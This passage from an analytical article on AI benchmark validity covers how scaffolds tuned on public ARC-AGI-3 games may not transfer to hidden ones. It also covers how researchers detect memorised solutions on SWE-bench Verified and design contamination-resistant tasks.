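|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by more than 20 points in the Standard scaffold but by only 2.5 points with the adapters. The adapter scores are now too close to the maximum to rank the strongest models. The Standard scores can still rank them, but they partly measure how well a model copes with losing its earlier reasoning. The adapter scores are the better measure of whether these models can learn unfamiliar games, and they show that the models can now learn games of this kind.

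### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Several groups have reported similar scores on the 25 public games, which developers can study. NVIDIA (2026) reached 100% with Claude Opus 5 in a scaffold called AVO. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a nearly perfect run with the same model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a scaffold called Tycho with a score of 100% and a cost of $2,986.

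NVIDIA and Strands both compare their results with a score of about 30% for Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the exact figure as 30.16%. This official score was measured on hidden games, so the comparison changes both the games and the scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on one set of games and 7.8% on another with the official scaffold, so the games alone can make a considerable difference. A fair baseline would be Opus 5's score with the official scaffold on the 25 games used to test the new scaffolds. That score would probably still be far below 100%, but it would show how much the new scaffolds added.

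People can also write the solution into a scaffold. ARC Prize did this deliberately with its Human Intelligence Harness, building in as much human intelligence as it could. The harness scored 95.3%, according to *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, a copy of ARC Prize's leaderboard. OpenClaw, a general scaffold with memory and tools for running code, scored 5.2%. Scores on the leaderboard are self-reported, and ARC Prize verifies them only in extraordinary cases.

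None of this shows that Strands did the same. Its scaffold saves each position of the board to a log and lets the model search the log and write programs. Over the 25 games, Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts. These tools seem useful for any game, and Strands has published the code. But we can't tell from the public games how much of the score would carry over to others.

The Kaggle competition provides some evidence about unseen tasks because entrants submit finished agents that run offline on hidden games. ARC Prize (2026) described the three leading entries at the end of June. The leading team, Tufa Labs, let a small open model write and run Python code, and found that hand-made tools hurt the results. The third-placed entrant reported that scores on the public games predicted leaderboard scores poorly. That entrant's scaffold could generate several candidate actions and choose among them, but its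 best run had all of these extra features turned off.

The final scores were much higher. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% on the leaderboard for a system that ran for nine hours on one graphics card. In Frieder's scaffold, the agent tests its ideas about a game with short series of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files it can read later. A developer can provide this kind of memory without knowing the game in advance.

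Even hidden games can influence a scaffold, because a team that submits several versions and keeps the one with the best leaderboard score has tuned on those games a little without seeing them. Across Kaggle's two ARC competitions, 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions, or about 12 per team. Organisers can avoid this by keeping another set of games for the final score.

### Scaffolds tuned by other AI systems

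A second AI system can now tune a scaffold without a person doing it by hand. It reads transcripts of the agent's work, changes the scaffold and keeps the changes that improve the score. It is easier to test whether these changes help on other tasks than it is with changes made by human developers, because researchers know exactly which tasks the tuning system has seen.

*Beyond Final Scores* includes a small experiment of this kind. Claude Opus 4.8 revised the Claude Code scaffold for another model, LongCat-2.0, over four rounds. It saw the agent's work on only three tasks, all about making computer systems run more efficiently. The researchers then froze the scaffold and tested it more widely. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores rose by 0.12 on the three tuning tasks and 0.06 on the other tasks of that type. With GPT-5.5 instead of LongCat-2.0, the gain on this type of task was 0.03.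 There was no clear gain on unrelated task families.

This result would have been hard to predict from the new instructions. They tell the agent to find out what the scoring program actually rewards, try a larger change when progress stalls, and protect its best version from late mistakes, which sounds like good advice for almost any project. Reading a scaffold is therefore not a reliable way to tell how widely it will help. The experiment was preliminary, with only three tuning tasks, and a more varied set might have produced a scaffold that helped more widely.

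The gain on the tuning tasks probably also includes some luck. Agents' scores vary between runs, so a tuning system that keeps whatever scored best will sometimes keep a change that did nothing. The part of the gain that came from luck disappears on new tasks.

### Tuning compared with extra attempts

Tuning a scaffold uses many runs, and an agent might do as well if it spent those runs on extra attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared tuning with extra attempts in July 2026 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and allowed each method five rounds.

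In one experiment, the agents had no access to the tests used to grade their work. A single attempt in the original scaffold succeeded 68.2% of the time on average. When the model made five attempts and chose one as the best, the success rate rose to 72.3%. An automatically tuned scaffold scored 67.4%, slightly worse than no tuning. For GPT-5.4, tuning lowered the score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

In another experiment, all the methods could use the tests. Five independent attempts solved 82.0% of the tasks at least once, only slightly more than the 79.0% that the tuned scaffold solved at least once in five attempts. This comparison is fairer than one using the tuned scaffold's single-attempt success rate of 69.7%.

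Even so, tuning could eventually be better value than extra attempts if the tuned scaffold helped on later tasks, because developers pay for tuning only once but pay for extra attempts on every new task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore also tuned a scaffold on 45 tasks, used another 10 to choose the best version and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after tuning.

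Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents*, had more success. Their system looks for tasks that an agent solves only some of the time, then compares the successful and failed runs to find weaknesses in the scaffold. They tuned one scaffold for GPT-6-sol and another for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 100 tasks of Terminal-Bench Hard. They then froze both scaffolds and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with four runs per task. Each model's success rate rose by 3.1 points.

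They also report a larger gain of 7.3 points for DeepSeek, but with an earlier version of the scaffold, which they singled out because it did best on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Those tasks were no longer unseen once they had been used to choose the version, so 3.1 points is the better estimate of transfer.

The two studies are broadly consistent, and both are compatible with a modest benefit on other command-line tasks. The earlier study's test had 34 tasks, so a gain of 3 points would have meant solving about one more task, which is too small a difference to detect reliably. Neither study tested a very different kind of work.

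A scaffold can also be fitted to a model. When Wang, Shi and colleagues swapped the scaffolds tuned for DeepSeek and GPT-6-sol, each model did worse than with its own. DeepSeek's scaffold had gained checks for evidence that a task was finished, while the changes to GPT-6-sol's mainly helped the model recover interrupted sessions and see which files had changed. These changes correct the tendencies of a particular model, so they may carry over to new tasks better than to new models.

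### Agents that adapt their scaffold during play

Wang, Zhu and colleagues found a clearer benefit in games. They ran agents on ARC-AGI-3's public games, either with a fixed scaffold or with one the agents could change while playing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% with the fixed scaffold, 59.3% when it could save and revise its memory, and 77.5% when it could also write new tools and instructions for itself. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1%, 25.9% and 38.2% under the same three conditions. Each agent had a budget of 2,000 actions.

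The agents wrote programs that compared successive screens or kept track of routes through a maze. These programs raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score on one game from 11.8% to 100%, but its score on another fell from 100% to 74.3%. The researchers suggest that tuning helps more on games because they leave more room for improvement than Terminal-Bench, where a command line and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks that agents can solve at all. Games also give frequent feedback, so an agent can tell whether a new tool works.

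Karten's results are consistent with this. In Continual Harness, 62% of the agent's actions came from routines it had written and saved earlier in the same game. In Hermes, most of the agent's tool calls ran one-off code that it did not save, and it often rewrote the same programs.

This tuning differs from that in the Terminal-Bench experiments. The agent writes notes and tools for one game, and nobody expects them to work in another. It also develops them from its own experience of playing, so they are evidence of its ability to learn. If people had studied the game and written the same maze program, the score might be the same, but we would learn much less about the agent.

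### Separating general support from task knowledge

These results suggest a working distinction between general support and task knowledge in scaffolds. General support is help that a developer could provide without knowing the task, such as memory, preserved reasoning or the ability to run code. Task knowledge is information about how to solve particular tasks, such as the rules of a game, a strategy or the right order of steps. The rule for moving disks in MAKER's prompt was task knowledge, while preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between moves was general support.

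The distinction can be hard to draw by inspection, as the general-sounding instructions in *Beyond Final Scores* showed. In a practical test, the developers first freeze the prompts, tools, memory rules, model, reasoning setting and budget. Somebody else then chooses tasks the developers have not seen and runs the frozen scaffold and a minimal one on them several times each. If the developers change the scaffold after seeing the results, they need new tasks for the next test.

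Running both scaffolds on the development tasks too helps show how much of the tuned scaffold's gain carries over to new tasks. Suppose the minimal scaffold scores 20% on the development tasks and 15% on the new ones, while the tuned scaffold scores 80% and 35%. Tuning then adds 60 points on the development tasks but only 20 on the new ones. The 20-point gain is the best estimate of how much the tuned scaffold helps in general. The 40-point difference between the gains may come from task knowledge, but it could also reflect lucky choices during tuning or new tasks that were too hard for the scaffold to help much.

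Some scaffold parts fall between the two categories. The runner-up among the June entries on Kaggle had a rule favouring exploratory clicks on small, rare-coloured shapes that look like buttons. The rule contains no information about any one game and may well help on hidden ones, but it would be useless for repairing a database. The hidden games share a format with the public ones, so a scaffold can pass the test on hidden tasks and still depend on knowledge of the whole problem family.

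The choice of hidden tasks limits what a successful test can prove. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have a narrow format, predictable rules and fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score shows that continued reasoning helps it learn new games of this kind. Somebody would have to run the same scaffold, without retuning it, on a job like speeding up a trading program to find out whether it helps there too.

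## Checking whether a model remembers the answers

ARC Prize can keep most of its games hidden, but many benchmarks consist of public problems with public solutions. One of these, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real bugs from 12 popular Python projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, it mainly tests whether models can fix simple bugs in well-known code, so it is not a test of long tasks. It is still a good example of what checks for remembered answers can find, because several groups have checked it, each with a different method.

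In each task, the agent gets the text of a bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. It changes the code, and the benchmark then runs tests the agent has not seen. Some of these tests failed on the old code and must now pass, while others already passed and must still pass. The project's programmers fixed each bug years ago, and their change is called the reference patch.

### How a fix gets into training data

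A fix to a public project appears in many places, including the code change, the discussion around it, the release notes and every later version of the project. A model trained on the current version of Django, a web framework that supplies many of the tasks, has been trained on the corrected lines even if the benchmark was not in its training data.

Researchers can sometimes search a model's training data for benchmark problems. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites a search that found copies of 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the training data of StarCoder, an open model. Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models, so they have to infer from a model's output whether it remembers the answers.

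A model can remember more or less of a fix. In one Django task, the software queries its database during a login even when there is no username:

| What the model remembers | In this task |
|---|---|
| Topic | Django once had a bug with missing usernames |
| File to change | `django/contrib/auth/backends.py` |
| Logic of the repair | stop before the query if the username or password is missing |
| Exact patch | the two added lines and where they go |

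The upper rows are weak evidence because the bug report's title names the method `ModelBackend.authenticate()`, and anyone who knows Django well could identify the file from that.

Even the last row can be hard to judge. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, given the task's identifier and part of the title, produced the right condition, including a check for a missing password that the prompt had not mentioned. OpenAI calls this the exact patch, but the model put the two lines before a step that looks for the username in another argument, while the reference patch puts them after it. The model's repair is wrong because it would turn away users whose name arrives in that other argument.

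### A recall probe and its missing control

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested in rounds whether models recalled tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Human experts split each bug report into fragments and ordered them from broad to specific. At first the model saw only the task's identifier and a few fragments, with no code, reference patch or tests. After each round the experts compared its answer with the hidden solution, looking for correct details that the prompt had not supplied. They then either revealed another fragment or stopped and asked the model for something more concrete. They graded the result as no recall, recall of a file or symbol (such as a function name), recall of the repair logic, or recall of patch or test content.

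For every model tested, more than 65% of the 500 tasks (325) showed clear evidence of leakage, and in more than 18% (90) the leakage reached the patch or test level.

The 18% is the more informative figure, because the 65% seems to include tasks on which the model only named the right file or function. Each new fragment also gave the model another hint and another try. Chen and colleagues report no error rate for the probe and did not run it on tasks written after the models were trained, where any apparent recall would have to be a good guess.

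Such a control matters a lot. Suppose the probe flags every remembered task and also flags a share *f* of the others. If it flags a share *r* in total, the share the model really remembers is

*m* = (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

If *r* is 65%, a false alarm rate of 20% means the model remembers 56% of the tasks, and a false alarm rate of 50% means it remembers 30%.

Prathifkumar and colleagues did use comparison tasks, but for a simpler test. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a bug report and asked which files the fix would change. They then repeated the test with bugs from five other popular Python projects, taken from BeetleBox, and with tasks from SWE-rebench, which keeps adding new ones. The table gives the two models' success rates as a range.

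| Tasks | All files, from the report alone | At least one file, from the report alone | At least one file, with a list of the project's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63–65% | 71–73% | 82–84% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43–45% | 60–69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17–19% | 35–39% | 82–87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 8–12% | 30–34% | 70–74% |

The large gap in the first column is weaker evidence of memory than it looks, because naming all the files is harder when a fix touches more of them, and Prathifkumar and colleagues did not match the tasks by number of files. The gap shrinks to roughly a factor of two when one correct file is enough, and it disappears for the tasks from January 2025 when the models also get a list of files.

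With those January tasks as the control, the formula estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet remembered 58% of SWE-bench Verified using the first column, and a negative share using the last. The sets clearly differ in how easy they are to guess, which violates the formula's assumption. An earlier study, *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, had the same problem. According to Prathifkumar and colleagues, it found that OpenAI's o3 identified the right file 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but less than 53% of the time on projects outside the benchmark. Some of that gap probably comes from memory of the tasks, but some may come from ordinary knowledge of famous projects.

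### Why OpenAI gave up the benchmark

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove bad tasks from a larger set. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, citing faulty tests, which can lower scores, and memorised solutions, which can raise them.

Engineers audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions. In another, the report describes one bug but the tests check for three. An agent that solved every other task but had no inside knowledge of the faulty ones would score about 84%.

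Tests can also be too lenient, a fault that likewise has nothing to do with whether a model remembers the answers. *SWE-ABS*, by Yu, Cao and colleagues, ran new, stricter tests on 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted. The new tests rejected 19.78% of them, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

To check for memorisation, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 had the solution and could vary its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific detail the answers contained, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed the solution. OpenAI published examples but no rates.

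The examples vary in strength. Given little more than an identifier, Gemini reproduced a changed text pattern and the line numbers of the change. This is hard to explain without memory, because line numbers are arbitrary. Opus quoted a comment and a few lines of code word for word, but the fix deletes those lines. An agent working on the task can read them in the project, so remembering them gives it little advantage.

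Memorized information helps a model more when the tests are faulty. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the bug report did not ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to Django adding this parameter around version 4.1. That information about a later release was enough to solve the task, even if the patch itself was not in the model's training data.

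Two months later, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Even if the model solved all 418 tasks that OpenAI did not classify as faulty, it must also have passed about 51 of the other 82 in an average run. The score is consistent with both of two explanations. OpenAI's engineers may have underestimated how well a strong model can guess unstated requirements, or the model may have remembered them.

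The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better. But OpenAI's evidence includes its own model, and Anthropic has also reported signs of memorisation in its models. OpenAI proposed SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but soon withdrew its endorsement in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

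Some researchers still use the old benchmark, sometimes with good reason. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) ran all 500 tasks to compare debugging tools. A model that remembers a fix will tend to succeed with every tool. This makes the difference between tools look smaller but does not obviously favour one of them.

### Comparing patches with the reference

Other detectors examine the solutions a model submits instead of questioning it. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) measured how much successful patches resembled the reference patch on larger programming tasks. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct added lines found in both patches divided by the number found in either, so a perfect copy scores 1.

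On refactoring tasks, in which the agent reorganises code without changing what it does, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.51 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.35. On test-writing tasks, the averages were between 0.08 and 0.11. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the agents wrote their solutions independently, but add that this does not rule out memorisation.

The refactoring patches have more lines in common than the third to a half that Raghavendra and colleagues infer from the Jaccard similarities. If two patches of equal length have a Jaccard similarity of *J*, they share a fraction 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of their lines, which comes to 68% for Opus and 52% for GPT-5.4. Raghavendra and colleagues also published only averages, which can hide a few outright copies among many original patches.

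High similarity does not prove copying, either. Refactoring often means moving existing lines, and 64% of these tasks specify the interface that the new code must have, so two programmers working independently would write many of the same lines. The method also misses cases where a model has memorized how a repair works but writes it with different names, because the similarity score will be low.

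### Solving the same task in separate sessions

*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) checked whether a model gave the same answer each time it attempted a task. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each of nine SWE-bench Verified tasks five times, each time in a new conversation containing only the bug report. The idea is that a model will repeat a fix it remembers but write a somewhat different one each time if it has to work the fix out.

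For each of two Django tasks, the model's five patches were identical and close to the reference. It wrote them without any analysis and finished in about five seconds. In a separate experiment, the model was not shown the project's code, yet all ten of its patches for these tasks fitted that code and passed the tests. This is better evidence of memorization than the identical patches, because a model can produce the same short, obvious fix every time without having memorized it.

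On a third task, the model produced five nearly identical patches that did not resemble the reference and did not work. Song thinks the model had memorised somebody else's solution, perhaps from an online discussion. A detector that measures only similarity to the reference would have missed this.

Song also tested the task on which Opus 4.5 had quoted a comment in OpenAI's example. Opus 4.6 wrote five different patches, and Song considers the earlier suspicion a false alarm. All five patches fitted the file but none passed the tests, which suggests that the model had learned the file well but not the fix. The two results are compatible because OpenAI's example showed at most that Opus 4.5 had learned the file, and the models were different versions.

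Song reports perfect separation between remembered and reasoned answers, using a score that combines similarity to the reference with sameness across sessions. The same score also decided which tasks counted as remembered, so the result doesn't show how often the score is wrong. Measuring that would require many more than nine tasks, each known by some other means to be remembered or not.

### Developers' own screening

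Only a model's developer can search its training data. Anthropic removes benchmark material it finds there, but still saw signs of memorisation in Claude Mythos Preview. So it had another Claude model compare every submitted patch with the reference solution and estimate the probability that the model that wrote the patch had memorised the solution. The comparison looked for signs such as distinctive comments, with instructions to ignore overlap that any competent programmer would produce. If any attempt at a task looked suspicious, Anthropic dropped the task for every model and recalculated the scores.

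At the main threshold, this filter removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench. Mythos's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which was 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement. But it also found that adding the flagged tasks back lowered the older models' scores and hardly changed Mythos's, as we would expect if Mythos had memorised some of the hard ones.

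The more remembered solutions the auditor misses, the less the filter proves, and Anthropic gives no error rate for the auditor. A short simulation by kmdupr33, in *anthropic-error*, compares an older model that solves 80% of 500 tasks with a newer one that solves those and half of the rest. It treats all of the newer model's extra solutions as remembered and gives them generally higher memorisation scores, which overlap with the scores of honest solutions. Filtering at 0.7 here would cut the newer model's lead only from 10 points to about 4.5, even though the whole lead comes from memory.

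Mythos's real lead shrank proportionally much less than that, and Anthropic saw similar gains on private tests, so its conclusion about the lead is probably right. But the lead is weak evidence of whether the scores themselves are accurate. If both models have memorized the same 50 fixes, both scores are too high, yet filtering may not change the gap between them.

Outsiders also need to know which tasks a developer flagged. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote that the improvement held after excluding the problems it had flagged as suspicious. ddxgz points out in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* that Anthropic did not list those problems, so nobody could apply the same filter to a competitor's model.

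### Does remembering raise the score?

A model may remember a fix that it could also have worked out. Suppose an agent remembers the exact patch for 90 of 500 tasks and solves all 90. If it could have solved 70% of them without memory, then memory added 27 solutions and raised its score by 5.4 percentage points. If it could have solved only 20%, memory added 72 solutions, or 14.4 points. A recall probe would find the same 90 tasks in both cases, so it doesn't measure how much memory raised the score.

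Anthropic describes a run in which the model seems to have both solved the problem itself and remembered the answer. It built and tested its own solution, and only then appeared to recall the reference patch, down to the exact helper functions.

Altering the tasks tests more directly whether a model remembers the answers. Anthropic found that most of the questions and answers in CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark about scientific charts, were in its training data. It then rewrote 100 questions, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos did better on the new versions than on the originals, so having seen the answers in training did not noticeably inflate its score. Models from Google and OpenAI also did better, which suggests that the new questions were slightly easier and could have hidden a small benefit from memorization.

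Chen and colleagues altered SWE-bench Verified in a similar spirit. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files, classes and functions throughout each project, changed the order of the code and rewrote the parts near the bug, while keeping the bug and the program's behaviour the same. In Django, for example, `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. All the models they tested did worse:

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
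|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

Where the changes were tested separately, renaming caused most of the drop in performance and rewording the bug reports caused almost none, so the models rely on familiar names. But an experienced Django programmer would also struggle for a while if somebody renamed everything in Django, and we would not call that programmer's knowledge cheating. The drop therefore reflects both memory of particular fixes and useful familiarity with the code.

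Chen and colleagues also applied the disguise to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, to check that it did not simply make tasks harder. The model solved 17.27% of them, or about 19, both with and without the disguise. If it had lost the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved 14 or 15 with it, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. The number of actions is more informative, because the disguise made the model take 76% more on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% more on the new tasks. Familiarity therefore seems to have saved it a lot of searching.

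A better test of memory would compare tasks with and without patch-level recall from the same project. If the disguise lowered scores much more on the tasks with recall, general knowledge of the project could not explain the difference. Gemini had the largest drop, but it ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop there can't be compared with its drop on the other 200.

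### What a clean result leaves open

*RepoRepair* (2026) checked for leakage on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller subset of the same benchmark. It found four cases in which Claude 4 named the right file that the system's search had missed, and concludes that contamination is well under control. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found signs of leakage in most of SWE-bench Verified. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they also tested for leakage differently. *RepoRepair* did not press the model to recall anything, and its check could hardly detect memorization when the search succeeded.

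A clean result is weak evidence if the probe often misses solutions that the model remembers. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of remembering a solution, and the probe detects half of all remembered solutions and never gives a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model remembers the solution is still 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. Developers could measure a probe's hit rate by training a copy of the model on some known solutions and counting how many the probe detects. None of these studies reports such a test.

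Even a perfect probe for memorized answers would not detect the benefit of training on similar problems. A model trained on thousands of Django fixes from outside the benchmark learns where Django's bugs tend to be and what its maintainers consider a good repair. It can then do very well on SWE-bench Verified without remembering any of the answers. This skill is real, but it may help much less on a company's private code.

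### Why long tasks are harder to probe

SWE-bench Verified is about as easy to probe for memorization as a programming benchmark can be, because most of its fixes are small and each has a reference patch. The refactoring changes in SWE Atlas have, on average, more than 30 times as many lines. A larger job can be done well in more ways, so a good solution doesn't have to resemble any particular one as closely.

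Comparing sessions also works less well. If an agent makes 200 decisions and has a 99% chance of repeating each one in a second run, it will repeat all 200 only 13% of the time. Two runs that draw on the same remembered solution will therefore usually produce different code.

Memory can still help a lot on a long task, because knowing where to look saves work. In one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions with the familiar names and 217 with the disguised ones. It submitted the same patch both times, so comparing patches would not have revealed the difference. With a limit of 100 actions, it would have succeeded with the familiar names and failed with the disguised ones.

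No one would expect a model to recite the whole C compiler that Carlini's agents wrote, but it could remember the design, the order in which to build the parts and where earlier projects went wrong. A probe could look for arbitrary details that two teams would rarely invent independently, such as odd names or a mistake copied from an older compiler. Finding several would be strong evidence of memory, but finding none would be very weak evidence that the model hadn't remembered the design.

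## Tasks whose answers could not have been in training

A recall probe can miss a solution that a model has memorised, so evaluators often prefer tasks whose solutions the model cannot have seen. They can write the tasks after training has ended, keep them private, randomise the details for each test, or choose problems that nobody has solved. Each method rules out a memorised answer, at least for a while, but training may still have included similar problems.

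### New tasks

If a programmer writes the kernel job and its solution after a model's training has ended, neither can be in the training data. The next model's training data may include both, so a benchmark of this kind needs a steady supply of new tasks.

Evaluators also have to know when training ended. Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date when the training data ends, but *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) points out that this date is not a full list of the training documents. A company may also train the model further on newer material. A new task can also have a solution that was published before training ended. If the trading program is slow for the same reason as a well-known public program, a model could reuse the published kernel even though the task is a day old.

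The simplest check compares one model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, at least one of GPT-4.1's top five predictions was right 74.4% of the time for periods it might have seen in training and 72.8% of the time for later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference (earlier minus later) runs from −5.3 to 8.5 points. This interval doesn't bound the effect of contamination, because the earlier and later periods also had different numbers of papers and may have differed in difficulty.

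### Comparing two models on old and new tasks

An older model can help to measure the difference in difficulty. Suppose its training ended before anybody published either set of tasks, while a newer model's training ended after the old tasks came out but before the new ones did. They get these scores, which are invented:

| | Old tasks | New tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40 | 38 | 2 |
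| Newer model | 70 | 50 | 20 |

The older model had seen neither set, so its 2-point difference suggests that the old tasks are slightly easier. If the newer model had seen neither set, we would expect about the same difference. The estimated inflation is therefore

(70 − 50) − (40 − 38) = 18 points

Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It implies that the newer model would have scored about 52 on the old tasks if it had not been exposed to them, still 12 points more than the older model.

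The calculation assumes that, without exposure, the newer model would have gained as many points on the old tasks as on the new ones. This is hard to justify when the two sets differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose the older model scores 40% on the old tasks and 10% on the new ones. If the newer model has seen neither set and has 3.5 times the odds of success on both, it will score 70% and 28%, and the formula will give 12 points of inflation although there is none. It is safer to use two sets on which the older model does about equally well.

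The sets also need to be large. With 100 tasks in each and independent results, the 95% confidence interval around the 18 points would be about ±19 points. Even a precise estimate wouldn't show that the model had memorised answers, because the 18 points would also include any benefit from training the newer model on exercises resembling the old tasks or tuning its scaffold on them.

*FIRE-Bench* (2026) comes close to this design. Its agents try to rediscover scientific findings, and it compares their results on tasks from before and after each model's cutoff. The cutoff is June 2024 for o4-mini and the end of September 2024 for GPT-5. Both models ran in the OpenHands scaffold. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which rise when an agent reproduces the original findings and fall when it makes wrong claims.

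| Difficulty | o4-mini, before cutoff | o4-mini, after | GPT-5, before cutoff | GPT-5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64.6 | 42.1 | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| Medium | 28.7 | 33.7 | 38.6 | 31.7 |
| Hard | 12.2 | 20.1 | 18.2 | 22.5 |

The agents did better on the older tasks in three of the six comparisons and worse in the other three, so there is no consistent sign of inflated scores. But this is weak evidence, because the 40 tasks are split into so many groups that each has very few. The largest gap, o4-mini's 22.5 points on easy tasks, includes a score with an uncertainty of ±21.4. *FIRE-Bench* also lacks a comparison model that had seen neither set, so it relies on its own division into easy, medium and hard tasks to control for difficulty.

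### Leaking the answers on purpose

Researchers can estimate the effect of contamination more cleanly by deliberately exposing a model to some tasks. *CleanScore* (2026) trained a model on 100 questions, withheld another 100, and compared how accuracy changed on each group. In another of its studies, the leak should have raised accuracy on the exposed questions by at least 5 points relative to the rest, but lowered it by 22, and the researchers treated the study as a failure. Training on a text evidently doesn't guarantee that a model learns the answers in it.

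*LeakScale* (2026) used arbitrary private facts that no model could work out. It taught half of them to one copy of a model and the other half to another copy, so each copy served as the control for the other. Exposure changed the scores, and the effect persisted after changes to the wording and structure of the tasks. Rewording a leaked task is therefore not a reliable way to make it safe to reuse. But the experiment measured deliberate exposure after the main training, and leaks from the web may have smaller effects.

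The effect of contamination also depends on the stage of training. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) added benchmark questions to a model's main training data and found that they had little effect until the model was trained further. When that further training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, some of the gain carried over to benchmarks that had not been leaked. A difference-in-differences estimate would count that part of the gain as real progress, which seems right.

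*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, compared two matched training runs, one with leaked benchmark material and one without. Removing the material lowered scores on several benchmarks but not on others. On one set of programming problems, the model scored close to zero either way. Some of the drops may also have come from losing useful training data, because the researchers removed more than 60,000 training examples for one benchmark alone.

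### Private tasks

Private tasks can stay useful for longer because nobody publishes their solutions. METR keeps most of its suite private, and ARC Prize also has hidden games.

Each use of a private task exposes it a little. To test a commercial model, evaluators normally have to send each task to the developer's servers, so the developer receives both the task and everything the agent writes in response. A contract can forbid the developer to train on this material, but outsiders have to trust it to comply. The contractors who time the tasks have also seen them.

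Secrecy also makes faulty tasks harder to find. When OpenAI reported that many tests in SWE-bench Verified were broken, anyone could inspect the tasks and check the claim. Outsiders cannot do this with a private suite, where broken tests may also be the cause of a low score.

### Random details in DreamBench-SWE

Evaluators can protect a task even when most of it is public by making success depend on a random detail. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) uses this method to test whether a coding agent can apply what it learned in earlier sessions. Each test consists of three sessions on one project. Early on, a reviewer might ask for all future exports from a module to carry a secret marker. In the third session, the agent must add a new export, which passes only if it reproduces the marker exactly. The marker is not in that session's prompt or in any file the agent can open.

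A cryptographic random number generator produces the secret strings, so no model can have memorised them. A model also has no realistic chance of guessing one, since eight random letters and digits, for example, allow almost three trillion combinations.

Singh ran 60 tests three times under each of four conditions. Without a memory system, the agent passed 21 of 180 runs. It passed 82 when the scaffold stored earlier events word for word, and 97 when it used the commercial memory service Mem0, configured to also store the literal text. This is in effect a scaffold ablation, and it shows that the agent needed some form of memory. The results were not clear enough to rank the two memory systems.

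The 21 passes show that including a random string in a test doesn't guarantee that an agent needs the string to pass. Singh reports that two of the ten test categories were weak because agents without memory already did too well on them. Running the tests without memory is a good control because it measures how often an agent succeeds without the information it supposedly needs.

Singh also states that the agents had network access, although their environment contained no answer files. Most of the tests reward exact recall of one earlier message. An audit of the first version classified 18 of its 22 tests this way, though the agent still had to write working code to pass them.

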